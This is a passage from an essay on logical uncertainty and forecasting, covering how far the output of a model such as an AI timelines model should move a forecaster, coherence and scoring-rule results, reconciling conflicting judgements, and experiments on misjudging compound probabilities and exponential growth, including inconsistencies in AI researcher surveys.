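Some statisticians keep the ordinary rules of probability and measure how far people break them. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) describe Savage's challenge as finding a way to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking or computing. They identify two existing kinds of answer. One loosens the requirement that a person who assigns probabilities to some claims must also assign them to every logical combination of those claims. The other, which the statistician I. J. Good suggested, gives up the principle that people should always use all their evidence. They propose instead using the rate of a person's incoherence as a guide to her uncertainty about logic and mathematics.

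A simple case shows what such a rate could be. The forecaster who bets on p and against q at her fair price of $60 for each $100 ticket is certain to lose at least $20 on total stakes of $200, or 10%. If she does only some of the work and moves to 55% for p and 45% for q, her credences improve and the certain loss falls to 5%.

The proposal gives a reason to doubt that logical learning is an ordinary update. Under the usual rules, someone who gives 30% to a mathematical claim such as "my assumptions imply arrival within three years" is already incoherent, so the standard arguments for Bayesian updating do not apply to her. On this view, running the model corrects a mistake in her beliefs rather than giving her new evidence. The correction may matter as much to her decisions as new evidence would, but reducing her rate of incoherence does not determine which beliefs she should change. She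 could eliminate the certain loss by lowering p to 40%, raising q to 60%, or moving both to the same value in between.

The betting argument is also weaker in practice than it sounds. If someone gives a 10% probability to each possible value of the billionth digit of π, only an opponent who has computed the digit can set up bets that are sure to make them lose.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every mathematical claim. The probabilities act as market prices, and the algorithm revises them as a slower process proves claims one at a time. The prices must be such that no trader using an efficient algorithm can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If no such trader can find a pattern in the remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7"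 settles near 10% for digits that nobody has had time to compute. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use and its guarantees concern the long run, so a forecaster can't use it to decide what to believe today. But the paper shows that a reasoner with limited computing power can meet a demanding standard of rationality while still being uncertain about mathematics.

### Learning that a theory explains old facts

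The philosopher Daniel Garber used uncertainty about logic to explain how a long-known fact could support a new theory. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein found that his new theory of gravity implied the extra shift, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But they were already certain of the shift, and in Bayesian terms evidence that is already certain cannot raise the probability of anything. Garber argued that the support came from learning that the theory implies the shift.

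This requires treating "Einstein's theory implies the shift in Mercury's orbit" as a separate claim with its own credence. Pettigrew shows that removing a possible world is not enough. The obvious one to remove is the world in which the theory is true and the orbit does not shift, but anyone certain of the shift already gives that world a weight of zero, so removing it changes nothing. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, added to Garber's treatment and described the problem as finding a new explanation for common knowledge.

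Suppose a physicist gives Einstein's theory a 50% chance of being true before anyone has calculated whether it implies the observed shift in Mercury's orbit. She thinks there is an 80% chance that it does if the theory is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. The first figure isn't higher because unseen matter near the Sun might be causing the shift instead. When she learns that the theory does imply the shift, her credence rises to 80%.

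This also explains how someone can learn from running a timelines model backwards over data she has already seen. If she did not know whether her assumptions implied the past trend, finding that they do should make her more confident in them. The effect is much weaker if she adjusted the assumptions until they fitted the trend, because they would then fit whether or not they were right.

### How much a result should change a forecast

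Garber's approach also allows a forecaster to calculate how far a model should move her. Let A be the claim that the milestone arrives within three years, and let I be the claim that her assumptions imply this. Before running the model she gives I a probability of 30%. She thinks A has a probability of 0.6 if I is true and 0.2 if it is false. Her forecast is therefore

P(A) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32

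She runs the model and finds that her assumptions imply arrival within three years. Her forecast rises from 0.32 to 0.6, although she has observed nothing new about AI. If the model had given a later date, her forecast would have fallen to 0.2. Before she ran it, the expected change in her forecast was zero, because a 30% chance of rising by 0.28 balances a 70% chance of falling by 0.12.

The size of the rise is the product of two factors:

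change in forecast = (1 − P(I)) × (P(A | I) − P(A | not I)) = 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28

The factor of 0.7 measures how unsure she was about what her assumptions implied. It would be zero for a perfect reasoner, whose P(I) would already be 1. The factor of 0.4, the gap between 0.6 and 0.2, measures how much she thinks her assumptions have to do with the actual date. The objection "garbage in, garbage out" is about this gap. If she distrusts her inputs so much that A has a probability of 0.32 whatever they imply, the gap is zero and the result is useless to her, however difficult the calculation was.

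In simple cases the gap is the probability that the assumptions are right. Suppose she gives her assumptions a 40% chance of being right. If they are wrong, she thinks there is a one in three chance of arrival within three years, whatever they imply. The probability of A is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.6 if the assumptions imply early arrival and 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2 if they do not. These are the figures she started with, and the gap between them is 0.4. If she gave the assumptions only a 5% chance, the gap would be 0.05, and the result would raise her forecast by less than four percentage points.

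The assumptions count as "right" here if they are correct about whether the milestone arrives within three years, even if they are wrong in many details. If the current horizon is really 15 hours and not 16, the date hardly changes. This is why Simon's argument about abstraction matters in practice. A forecaster who thinks the details mostly do not matter can have a fairly large gap even though she knows her model is false in many ways.

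She also has to trust the computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Beisbart later argued that people may reasonably rely on simulations as they rely on their senses or on what others tell them. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado disagree, arguing that trust in mathematics, or in the experts who wrote a program, does not automatically carry over to the program, which needs its own track record. The formula can account for doubt about the program. If the forecaster thinks her program has a 95% chance of giving the right answer about I, its output raises her credence in I to 89% instead of 100%, and her forecast rises to 0.56. If she thinks the chance is 80%, her forecast rises only to 0.45.

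### When the calculation is worth doing

A forecast can change without affecting any decision. Pettigrew uses Good's theorem on the value of information to argue that someone should do a piece of logical reasoning if its expected benefit to their later decisions is greater than its cost. If Savage's bettor wins $10 for naming the digit correctly, a guess is worth $1 on average and computing the digit would raise this to $10. She should therefore compute it only if doing so costs her less than $9, and may otherwise guess.

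The forecaster can calculate the value of running the model in the same way. Suppose she can spend $40,000 on preparations that will save her $100,000 if the milestone arrives within three years and nothing otherwise. At her current forecast of 0.32, the expected saving is $32,000, so she does not prepare. If the model raises her forecast to 0.6, the expected saving is $60,000, and preparing leaves her $20,000 better off on average. If the model lowers it to 0.2, she still does not prepare and gains nothing. The chance that her forecast rises to 0.6 is 30%, so the expected value of running the model is $6,000.

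If she trusted her assumptions less, the calculation could be worth nothing for this decision. She would not prepare, whatever the model's output, if the output could raise her forecast to 0.39 at most, even though the calculation would still change her forecast slightly.

The gain in accuracy also shrinks quickly as the gap narrows. If the forecaster scores her forecast by its squared distance from the truth, she expects a score of 0.218 without the model and 0.184 with it. The improvement of 0.034 is P(I) × (1 − P(I)) times the square of the gap. If her trust in the assumptions halves, the gap also halves, and she loses three-quarters of the benefit.

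Pettigrew's rule also explains why the same ignorance can be reasonable in one person and careless in another. A first-year student who has just learned to test formulas with truth tables may reasonably be unsure of a law that her teacher has proved a hundred times, because checking it would take her much longer. Spreadsheets have made many calculations so easy that a planner with ten probabilities has little excuse for not multiplying them. An ideal reasoner can do all such work without effort, so Pettigrew concludes that she should be logically omniscient. She need not know every fact about the world, because observation still takes her some effort.

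The forecaster's move from 0.32 to 0.6 also depends on the assumption that the result does not change how much she trusts her inputs. She gave them a 40% chance of being right before she knew what they implied. If she finds that they imply arrival in three years, and this seems absurd to her, she may decide that 40% was too high.

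## What to do when a model's output conflicts with direct judgement

A direct judgement is a forecast of the final quantity made without computing it from parts. Suppose the factory planner judged, before she used her spreadsheet, that the factory had a 60% chance of opening on schedule, and the spreadsheet gives 35%. She cannot keep the 60%, her ten inputs and the formula that multiplies those inputs, because together they are inconsistent. She can accept the 35%, revise some of the inputs, or reject the formula, which assumes that delays are independent.

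The inconsistency means that something has to change, but it doesn't determine what. Savage, the statistician who posed the problem of the digit of π, saw this as a gap in his own theory of probability. "An inconsistency is typically removable in many different ways," he wrote, and he had no rule for choosing among them. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) quote this remark in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* and try to supply such a rule.

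### Accepting the output

The usual reason for accepting the model's output is that each input is easier to estimate than the final outcome. The planner knows a good deal about permits and foundations, but people are bad at multiplying ten numbers in their heads. If she checks the inputs and the formula and finds no errors, the mistake is most likely in her direct estimate of 60%.

When a model's output conflicts with direct judgement, the first step is to check the model for errors. Krahn, Naglie and colleagues (1997), in *Primer on Medical Decision Analysis*, tell doctors how to find structural and programming errors in a decision model and how to interpret its results. In *What to do when your model results are ridiculous*, on the blog of the software company Lumina, a decision analyst writes that the cause is often a mistyped formula, or a constant that someone divided by instead of multiplying.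 Sometimes exhaustive checks find no error, and the analyst slowly realises that the intuition was wrong.

Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, argue against the assumption, made by some analysts, that the more complex calculation always takes precedence. They admit to having taught this to business students in the early 1960s. A model may require answers to unfamiliar hypothetical questions, while the direct judgement may rest on many similar judgements that the person has since been able to check. If the planner has built 20 comparable factories and 12 opened on time, she has good grounds for her 60% estimate and should suspect the spreadsheet.

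Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI milestones that have never occurred, so there is less reason to trust direct judgement about them. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have changed their forecasts in response to their own timelines models. But a model's inputs can be just as unfamiliar as its output. A forecaster who has never seen AI speed up AI research has no experience to draw on when estimating either the size of that effect or the date it leads to.

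### Revising an input

Brown and Lindley also describe what sensible people do informally when their estimates conflict. They make the largest change to the estimate with the most "give", which is the amount they would expect an estimate to shift if they thought about it longer without any new information. A 50% chance that a coin lands heads has almost no give, while a 50% chance that Cambridge will win the next Boat Race against Oxford has a lot.

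A forecaster can work backwards from her own date to find how far her inputs would have to change to produce it. In the seven-doublings example, the inputs implied a date 28 months away, while the forecaster had vaguely thought "a decade or so". To get 120 months by changing only the doubling time, she would have to raise it from four months to 17. If she changed only the required horizon, she would need 30 doublings instead of seven, so the milestone would require tasks that take about eight million working years. Even with seven months per doubling, it would require tasks that take over 1,000 working years. If she can't believe any of these, she has to accept an earlier date or find something wrong with the equation.

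Sometimes the conflict arises because the person had different questions in mind when making two of the judgements. Brown and Lindley describe a senior official who helped a government agency weigh the possible harms from nuclear waste. He judged one death to be as bad as 20 cases of sterility, and one "sub-normal" child to be as bad as two deaths, which makes one such child as bad as 40 cases of sterility. When asked to compare the child with sterility directly, he had said 1.1 cases. He had been thinking of population growth when he compared sterility with death, and of personal anguish when he compared sterility with the birth of the child. Once he saw this, he reconciled his answers with little difficulty. A timelines forecaster could make the same mistake by taking "automated coder" to mean a system that passes coding tests when she chooses the required horizon, but a system that replaces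 a whole engineering department when she judges the date.

### Rejecting the structure

A direct judgement may contain knowledge that the model leaves out. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 45% chance that one contractor's punctuality decides everything, and otherwise the delays are independent. The right answer is then 0.45 × 90% + 0.55 × 35%, or about 60%. She may have sensed this from experience without stating it. If so, the error is in the spreadsheet's formula, which assumes the delays are always independent, and not in her intuition.

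*Models vs beliefs*, a forum post, treats it as normal for a model's output to differ from its builder's beliefs. The author's model of basketball players' quality ranks one player about 45th of the century, but he would bet on 22nd, the ranking of an expert he trusts more than the model. A commenter adds that people usually build partial models first. If the true quantity is A + B + C + D + E and the model so far contains only A + B + C, its builder can learn from it without believing the total.

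A more radical complaint is that the model describes the wrong set of possibilities. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on when explicit probabilities help, compares this to sitting down at a poker table without knowing the rules or what a deck of cards contains. A person in that position should ask what the game is before calculating odds. The essay expresses doubt that models such as Ajeya Cotra's, which projects the growth of computing power forward to the arrival of transformative AI, capture enough of how the world works for their probabilities to mean much. It also notes that several reviewers of Joseph Carlsmith's report on existential risk from AI disagreed with how he framed the steps of the argument, so changing the probability of each step would not have answered them.

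The essay quotes an example from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If someone has 15 bits of evidence that Mars is in the east and 14 bits that it is in the west, she should wonder whether Mars moves, rather than conclude that it is slightly more likely to be in the east. Strong evidence on both sides is a sign that her model is missing something.

A forecaster can use this response to dismiss any unwelcome result, because every model leaves something out and "the structure is wrong" is therefore always true in some sense. The objection is worth taking seriously when the forecaster can name what is missing and work out which way it would move the answer, as the planner can with her contractor.

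### A guaranteed gain without new data

One kind of conflict is incoherence, where a set of probabilities breaks the rules of probability. In this case, a mathematical theorem gives a change that is certain to help, even if nobody knows which belief is wrong.

Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to an automated coder and a 40% chance to superintelligence, both by 2035. She accepts that superintelligence would be able to do a coder's work, so her second probability should not be higher than her first. This mistake is easy to make. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) explains that the more specific of two possibilities can seem more likely because it is more representative of what people have in mind.

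The Brier score is the sum of squared errors from the accuracy argument, so lower is better. If both events happen, she scores 0.7² + 0.6² = 0.85. The table compares her forecast with three coherent ones:

| Automated coder, superintelligence | Both happen | Only the automated coder | Neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40% (original) | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 35%, 35% | 0.845 | 0.545 | 0.245 |
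| 30%, 30% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 40%, 40% | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Moving both probabilities to 35% improves her score in every case, even though she has learned nothing new about AI. The statistician Bruno de Finetti first proved results of this kind for squared errors. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extends them to every continuous scoring rule that is "proper", meaning that a person minimises her expected penalty only by announcing what she believes. With squared errors, someone who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 if she announces 60% and 0.2425 if she announces 65%. Simple distance from the truth is not a proper rule, because the same person would expect a penalty of 0.48 if she announced 60% and 0.47 if she announced 65%.

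The theorem shows that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better however events turn out, and that no rival to a coherent set does at least as well in every case. Later work, including *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), covers scores that are not simple sums over events. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) covers forecasts of numerical quantities and infinitely many forecasts at once.

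The proof is easiest to see on a graph, with the probability of an automated coder on one axis and that of superintelligence on the other. The three possible outcomes are the points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). Coherent forecasts are weighted averages of these points, so they fill the triangle between them. The forecast f = (0.3, 0.4) lies just outside, and the nearest point in the triangle is g = (0.35, 0.35). Because the triangle has no dents, moving to its nearest point brings the forecast closer to every point in it, including all three corners. For each corner v,

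|v − g|² ≤ |v − f|² − |f − g|²

The Brier score is the squared distance from her forecasts to the corner that represents the actual outcome. It therefore falls by at least the square of the distance moved, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. This guaranteed improvement is small, but it grows with the square of the disagreement. Had she said 20% and 80%, moving both to 50% would have lowered her score by at least 0.18.

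### What the theorem does not guarantee

Computing one belief from the other does not have the same guarantee. If the forecaster trusts her 30% and lowers her probability of superintelligence to match, she scores 0.98 when both events happen, worse than her original 0.85. If she trusts her 40% and raises her probability of the automated coder to match, she does worse when neither happens. Both forecasts are coherent and either could turn out best, but each assumes that a different one of her original numbers was right.

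Not every compromise beats her original forecast in all three cases. If she gives both events the same probability, it has to be between about 34.8% and 35.4% to do so. A third for each, for example, doesn't beat her original forecast if both events happen.

The guarantee also applies only to the total. When both events happen, the move to 35% improves her forecast of the automated coder and worsens her forecast of superintelligence. Someone whose decisions depend only on when superintelligence arrives might therefore gain nothing from the move.

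The compromise's advantage also depends on there being only three possible outcomes. If superintelligence could arrive without an automated coder, there is a fourth, in which her original forecast does better, scoring 0.45 against the compromise's 0.545. Her original numbers are then coherent if she gives this outcome a probability of at least 10%, the difference between 40% and 30%. She can test whether she rejects the claim that superintelligence requires an automated coder by asking whether she believes the outcome is that likely. If she would put its probability below 5%, the compromise is still better on average.

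For the same reason, the theorem does not help the planner. Ten probabilities of 90% and a 60% chance of opening on time are coherent, because some pattern of linked delays would produce them. They conflict only if the delays are independent, which is a claim about contractors and permits, not a rule of probability. Most conflicts between a model and a direct judgement are like the planner's. The theorem's guarantee applies only if the forecaster also believes the model's structure, as in the earlier example, where the claim given 60% credence included four-month doublings all the way to the milestone.

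People do seem to need the correction. Osherson, Lane and colleagues found in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment* that none of the students who estimated the chances of weather events gave coherent estimates, though their answers were close to a coherent set. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, reports earlier findings that giving more weight to coherent judges can make combined forecasts more accurate.

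### How far to move each estimate

A forecaster who knows which of her estimates are more reliable can do better than split the difference. Lindley and colleagues compare her to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances don't quite fit together. The surveyor adjusts all the measurements until they are geometrically consistent, changing the least precise ones most.

In one example, a person directly judges the chance of a major energy crisis in the United States within ten years to be 70%. The person also judges that a crisis is 50% likely if some other event happens and 80% likely if it does not, and gives that event an even chance, which implies 65%. If the errors in these judgements are equally large and independent, the 65% should get twice the weight of the 70%, because it averages two judgements, whose errors partly cancel. The reconciled figure is 67%, and it is three times as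 precise as the direct judgement, where precision means one divided by the variance. If the chance of the other event is also a guess, the reconciled figure is still 67%. The inputs change too, with the 50% becoming 52%, the 80% becoming 82% and the even chance becoming 49%.

The gain in precision depends heavily on the errors being independent. With correlations of 0.5 between them, the answer stays at 67% but the precision rises by only half instead of tripling. In other cases, correlation changes the answer too. Suppose the planner's direct judgement of 60% is typically off by 15 points, and that its error is independent of the errors in her inputs. If each input is typically off by five points, independently of the others, the spreadsheet's 35% is typically off by about six points and she should settle a little under 40%. If the same optimism or pessimism shifts all ten inputs together,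 the 35% is typically off by about 19 points and she should settle at around 50%.

This requires her to judge how good her own judgements are, and those second-order judgements may be inconsistent too. Lindley and colleagues avoid an endless regress by assuming that a perfectly coherent investigator supplies the second-order judgements, which they acknowledge is open to philosophical objection. They also admit that it is hard to get such numbers from people.

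A weighted average is also the wrong tool when the estimates are very far apart. In an example that Brown and Lindley base on real work for the Federal Energy Administration, one method estimates demand for lighting at 2 billion kilowatt-hours, give or take 20%, and another at 4 billion, give or take 40%. The standard formula, which weights each estimate by its precision, would combine them into about 2.1 billion, give or take 18%. That range is narrower than either of the original ranges, even though those barely touch and the estimates differ by a factor of two. Soares's advice is better here. A forecaster can compromise if the gap is no bigger than the errors she expected. But if it is much bigger, at least one estimate is wrong in a way she has not allowed for, and she should look for the mistake.

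### Adjusting the inputs until the output looks right

Revising the inputs until the output matches the original judgement is the easiest way to learn nothing from a model. If the planner dislikes her 35%, she can get back to her original 60% by raising each of the ten probabilities from 90% to 95%. No single change looks dishonest, because she was never sure of any of them to within five points.

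If she would have kept adjusting until she reached 60% whatever the first output had been, the final output was certain in advance, so it contains no information even for someone who is bad at arithmetic. It may also do harm, because she now has a calculation that appears to confirm her intuition, and a colleague who averages the two will count the same opinion twice. A model adjusted to fit a prior opinion also provides a very coherent story, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman warned in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly that people feel confident when they can build a simple and coherent story, regardless of how well grounded it is.

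A forecaster can bias a model toward her own opinion without intending to. If she searches for errors only when a result surprises her, she will find the errors that pushed the output away from her opinion and leave the ones that pushed it closer.

However, a rule against changing inputs after seeing the output would be too strict. Phillips (1984), in *A theory of requisite decision models*, treats people's unease about a model's results as what drives its improvement, and *Common sense and hard decision analysis* (2009) warns against both relying on common sense alone and trusting a model unquestioningly. A revision is legitimate if the reason for it would be just as good even if the revision moved the output the other way. The planner may raise the figure for the permit because the permit arrived yesterday, but she should then also look for reasons to lower the other nine inputs.

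She can keep to this more easily if she writes down what she expects before running the model. Brown and Lindley point out that someone who makes only the judgements her model needs will never discover a conflict, because she has nothing to compare the output with. If she waits until she has seen the output, she may persuade herself that she had expected something like it.

Before running the model, a planner should write down her own forecast and the result she expects from the model. Suppose she gives a factory a 60% chance of opening on time but expects the spreadsheet to show 55%, because it leaves out a reserve contractor she could call in. If it shows 35%, the result is 25 points below her forecast. Five of those points come from the contractor, and the result gives her no reason to drop that adjustment. The other 20 come from misjudging what her own inputs implied. If she still believes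 the inputs and the formula, her new forecast should be about 40%.

She can also record a range for each input in advance. If she gives each of the ten steps an 85% to 95% chance of being on time, the output can be anything from 20% to 60%. She may still settle on 60%, but she and anyone who reads her original notes will know that she had to set every input to the top of its range to get there.

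## Experiments on unaided inference and on forecasts built from parts

Computing a forecast makes it more accurate when the error in people's unaided inference is larger than the error from the computation's inputs and structure. The factory planner had expected 60% and her inputs implied 35%, so her inference was off by 25 points. If her inputs were too optimistic and the real chance was 20%, the spreadsheet was 15 points too high and her direct judgement was 40 points too high. If her inputs were too pessimistic and the real chance was 60%, the spreadsheet was 25 points too low and her direct judgement was exactly right, because her error in inference cancelled the error in her inputs.

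Poor inputs count against computing only if the direct judgement avoids them. Write a for the error that comes from the inputs and structure, and b for the further error of combining them in one's head. The spreadsheet is off by a. A direct judgement that rests on the same ten steps is off by a + b, and its average squared error is

E[(a + b)²] = E[a²] + E[b²] + 2E[ab]

This is larger than the spreadsheet's E[a²] unless the two errors tend to offset each other, as the worrier's did. So a planner who thinks about the permit and the foundations and then guesses does not protect herself from bad inputs by refusing to multiply them. She would protect herself if she ignored the steps and judged from her record, in which 12 of her last 20 factories opened on time, because that judgement has different sources of error.

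Researchers can measure b alone by giving people correct premises and asking what follows. To compare the two methods as a whole, they need questions that have known answers and that people can answer both directly and from parts.

### Chains of likely events

Maya Bar-Hillel tested unaided inference in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) by asking participants to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. In the best-known version, the single event was drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The series was drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag in which 90% were red. Most people preferred the series, although its probability was 0.9⁷, or 48%. When the series required at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with 10% red, most preferred the single draw, although the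 series had the better chance, at 52%.

Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates of a compound event's probability stay too close to the probabilities of its components. They overestimate the chance that everything in a series happens, which is the error planners make, and underestimate the chance that at least one thing does. The second error would lead a planner to dismiss ten independent 5% risks, which together have a 40% chance of producing at least one mishap.

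The participants knew what was in the bags and how the draws worked, so wrong inputs can't explain their errors. But the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size. Someone who thought the seven red marbles had a 51% chance would choose the same gamble as someone who thought 85%, and choosing a 48% chance over a 50% chance makes a gambler only slightly less likely to win.

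Errors in combining probabilities can make AI timeline forecasts too early or too late. A forecaster who thinks a milestone requires many separate advances will tend to expect it too early, because she overestimates the chance that all of them arrive. If she thinks any one of four independent approaches would be enough, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%, but she will tend to guess lower.

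### Underestimating growth

The classic study of exponential growth provides less clean evidence than Bar-Hillel's. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people a pollution index with values of about 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and asked for its value in the tenth year. The index grew by a factor of about 2.7 each year, which would take it to roughly 22,000. Ninety per cent of participants gave less than half of this. A follow-up by Wagenaar and Timmers, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describes the typical answer as assuming a constant growth rate, but with an exponent less than a fifth of the true one. With exactly a fifth of the true exponent, the index would rise from 148 to only about 400 by the tenth year.

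However, the first five numbers in a series do not determine the sixth. A participant who expected a government to act before pollution rose 150-fold was making a prediction about the world, and perhaps a sensible one. So are people who expect the trend in METR's time horizons to bend. If they are wrong, the error is in an input or the structure, and no computation would correct it.

A later study, Stango and Zinman's *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), is more useful here because loan terms do imply an interest rate. It used a national survey that asked Americans to imagine buying $1,000 worth of furniture in 12 monthly instalments. Respondents said how much they would repay in total, and then what interest rate that amounted to. Someone who repays $1,200 may divide the extra $200 by $1,000 and answer 20%. The annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower pays the loan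 down all year and on average owes little more than half of it. Nearly all the households underestimated the rate implied by their own figures. Those that underestimated it more also borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other differences between households.

How growth is described greatly affects what people infer from it. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports an experiment on an imaginary epidemic, with 102 to 116 answers per group. The correct answers are based on 974 initial cases spreading for 30 days. One group read that cases grew by 9% or 26% a day. The other read that cases doubled every eight or three days, which are nearly the same rates. Another question asked how many cases people would avoid by slowing the fast spread to the slow one.

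| Question | Growth rates: median answer (correct answer) | Share biased | Doubling times: median answer (correct answer) | Share biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread | 5,000 (12,923) | 65% | 15,000 (13,105) | 41% |
| Fast spread | 15,000 (999,253) | 90% | 256,000 (997,376) | 67% |
| Cases avoided | 8,600 (986,330) | 94% | 82,000 (984,271) | 87% |

For the fast spread, the median answer was too low by a factor of 67 when people read a growth rate and by a factor of about four when they read a doubling time. Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day, without compounding, gives about 8,600. The median of 15,000 from people who read a growth rate is much closer to that linear estimate than to the correct answer.

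These figures allow a rough test of the seven-doublings model, in which the milestone is 28 months away. In the doubling-time group, the median answer for the fast spread corresponds to eight doublings instead of ten. A forecaster who felt growth at four-fifths of its true pace would expect the milestone in 35 months, seven months late. Confusing a seven-month doubling time with a four-month one would put her forecast off by 21 months, so the error in the input matters more for her than the error in computing. The computing error is larger if she holds the same belief as a growth rate, 19% a month. In the growth-rate group, the median answer was the number of cases on day 12, not day 30. A forecaster with that sense of growth would expect the milestone in about 71 months, which is 43 months late and about twice the error from confusing the two doubling times.

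The calculation suggests that people who already think in doubling times have less to gain from the simplest timelines model than its defenders might suppose. However, applying a result about epidemics to AI is a stretch, and people may make different errors when guessing a date than when guessing a quantity.

Other changes of presentation also help, though none adds information about what is growing. Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that people do much better with a series that falls than with one that rises, and about 25% of them reached the correct answer when the series was in numbers. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each extrapolated 20 graphs during the coronavirus epidemic. They underestimated growth most on linear axes at a late stage of the epidemic, and did better on logarithmic ones.

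Many people also contradict themselves. The number of cases avoided is the difference between the fast and the slow totals. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* compares each person's estimate of the cases avoided with the difference between their own two totals. Among people who saw the question about avoided cases first, 66% of those who read growth rates and 76% of those who read doubling times gave a number smaller than that difference. Only 14% and 5%, respectively, gave exactly the difference. More people did so if they had estimated the two totals beforehand, presumably because they could then subtract. This is direct evidence of logical non-omniscience, since the answers are inconsistent whether or not either total was right.

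### Knowing when to calculate

Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, separate arithmetic problems from conceptual ones, such as a general misunderstanding of exponential growth or a task too complex for the person to set up. A calculator can remove only the arithmetic problems. For example, a saver who does not realise that interest earns interest will still use it to do the wrong calculation.

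A ready-made forecasting model has an advantage over a calculator here because somebody else has already set up the problem. But a user who could not have set it up would find it hard to notice if the equation were wrong.

*Misperception of Exponential Growth* reports that participants, who had money at stake, strongly overestimated their own accuracy. The amount they would pay for arithmetic help was almost unrelated to how much it would have improved their answers. Pettigrew's rule that people should do a piece of reasoning when its expected benefit exceeds its cost is sound, but a person who misjudges her own accuracy will apply it badly and skip calculations she ought to do. A forecaster who feels sure she already knows what her assumptions imply should perhaps treat that confidence as a weak reason to run the model, at least when running it takes only a few minutes.

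In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the five days up to 21 March 2020. Their estimates rose in almost a straight line, too high on the first three days and too low on the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7% on average. According to the title, correcting this misperception increased support for social distancing.

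### Two dates for nearly the same event

Direct judgements about when AI will reach major milestones vary by decades with the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and of "full automation of labor" by 2116. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a curve to each set of three, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The resulting dates are therefore not the median of the respondents' own dates, although people often call them medians.

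High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor applies the same standard to every occupation. Respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

If an occupation consists of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, and perhaps earlier, because some tasks belong to no occupation. The forecasts put full automation 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, so both the order and the size of the gap are wrong.

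Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. One difference between the questions is that only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. The forecast for full automation reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, and a straight line between those points gives about 15% in 2047, when the forecast for tasks reaches 50%. For disruption alone to explain that gap, respondents would have to expect, with a probability of 70%, a disaster large enough to prevent full automation by 2047. The true curve probably rises faster at first than a straight line, but even if it had reached 20% by 2047, the probability of disaster would have to be 60%. That is hard to believe of people who mostly expected several milestones within ten years.

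Grace, Stewart and colleagues add in their 2024 preprint that respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, or may have been thinking about adoption despite the instructions. If so, the two groups were considering different events, and their answers do not conflict.

The order of the questions also differed. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go, so they had in effect started to break the question into parts. The date for all occupations is the date for the slowest one, and people who have just tried to think of the slowest may give a more considered answer. Bar-Hillel's result also suggests this, since people overestimate the chance of completing a long series, and "every task" is a very long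 one. But thinking about surgeons might also make people too pessimistic about other occupations. We can't tell from the survey which date is the worse forecast.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that 1,714 participants answered the question about tasks and a different 774 answered the one about occupations, so no researcher is on record as believing both dates. Still, the gap between the dates shows that the forecast depends heavily on which question a researcher is asked.

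A second comparison in the same survey avoids the problem with definitions. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Someone with settled beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

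The survey also contains a small forecasting model. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the progress needed to reach human level had taken place in that time. If someone has worked for five years and thinks the field covered a fifth of the distance in that time, their answers imply another 20 years at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, compared with 24 years when the survey asked directly about high-level machine intelligence and 93 years for full automation. The 19-year and 24-year figures support each other less than their closeness suggests, because the calculation ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. The calculation also gives a date for only one area, whereas doing every task requires human-level progress in all of them.

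The gap between tasks and occupations has appeared in every round:

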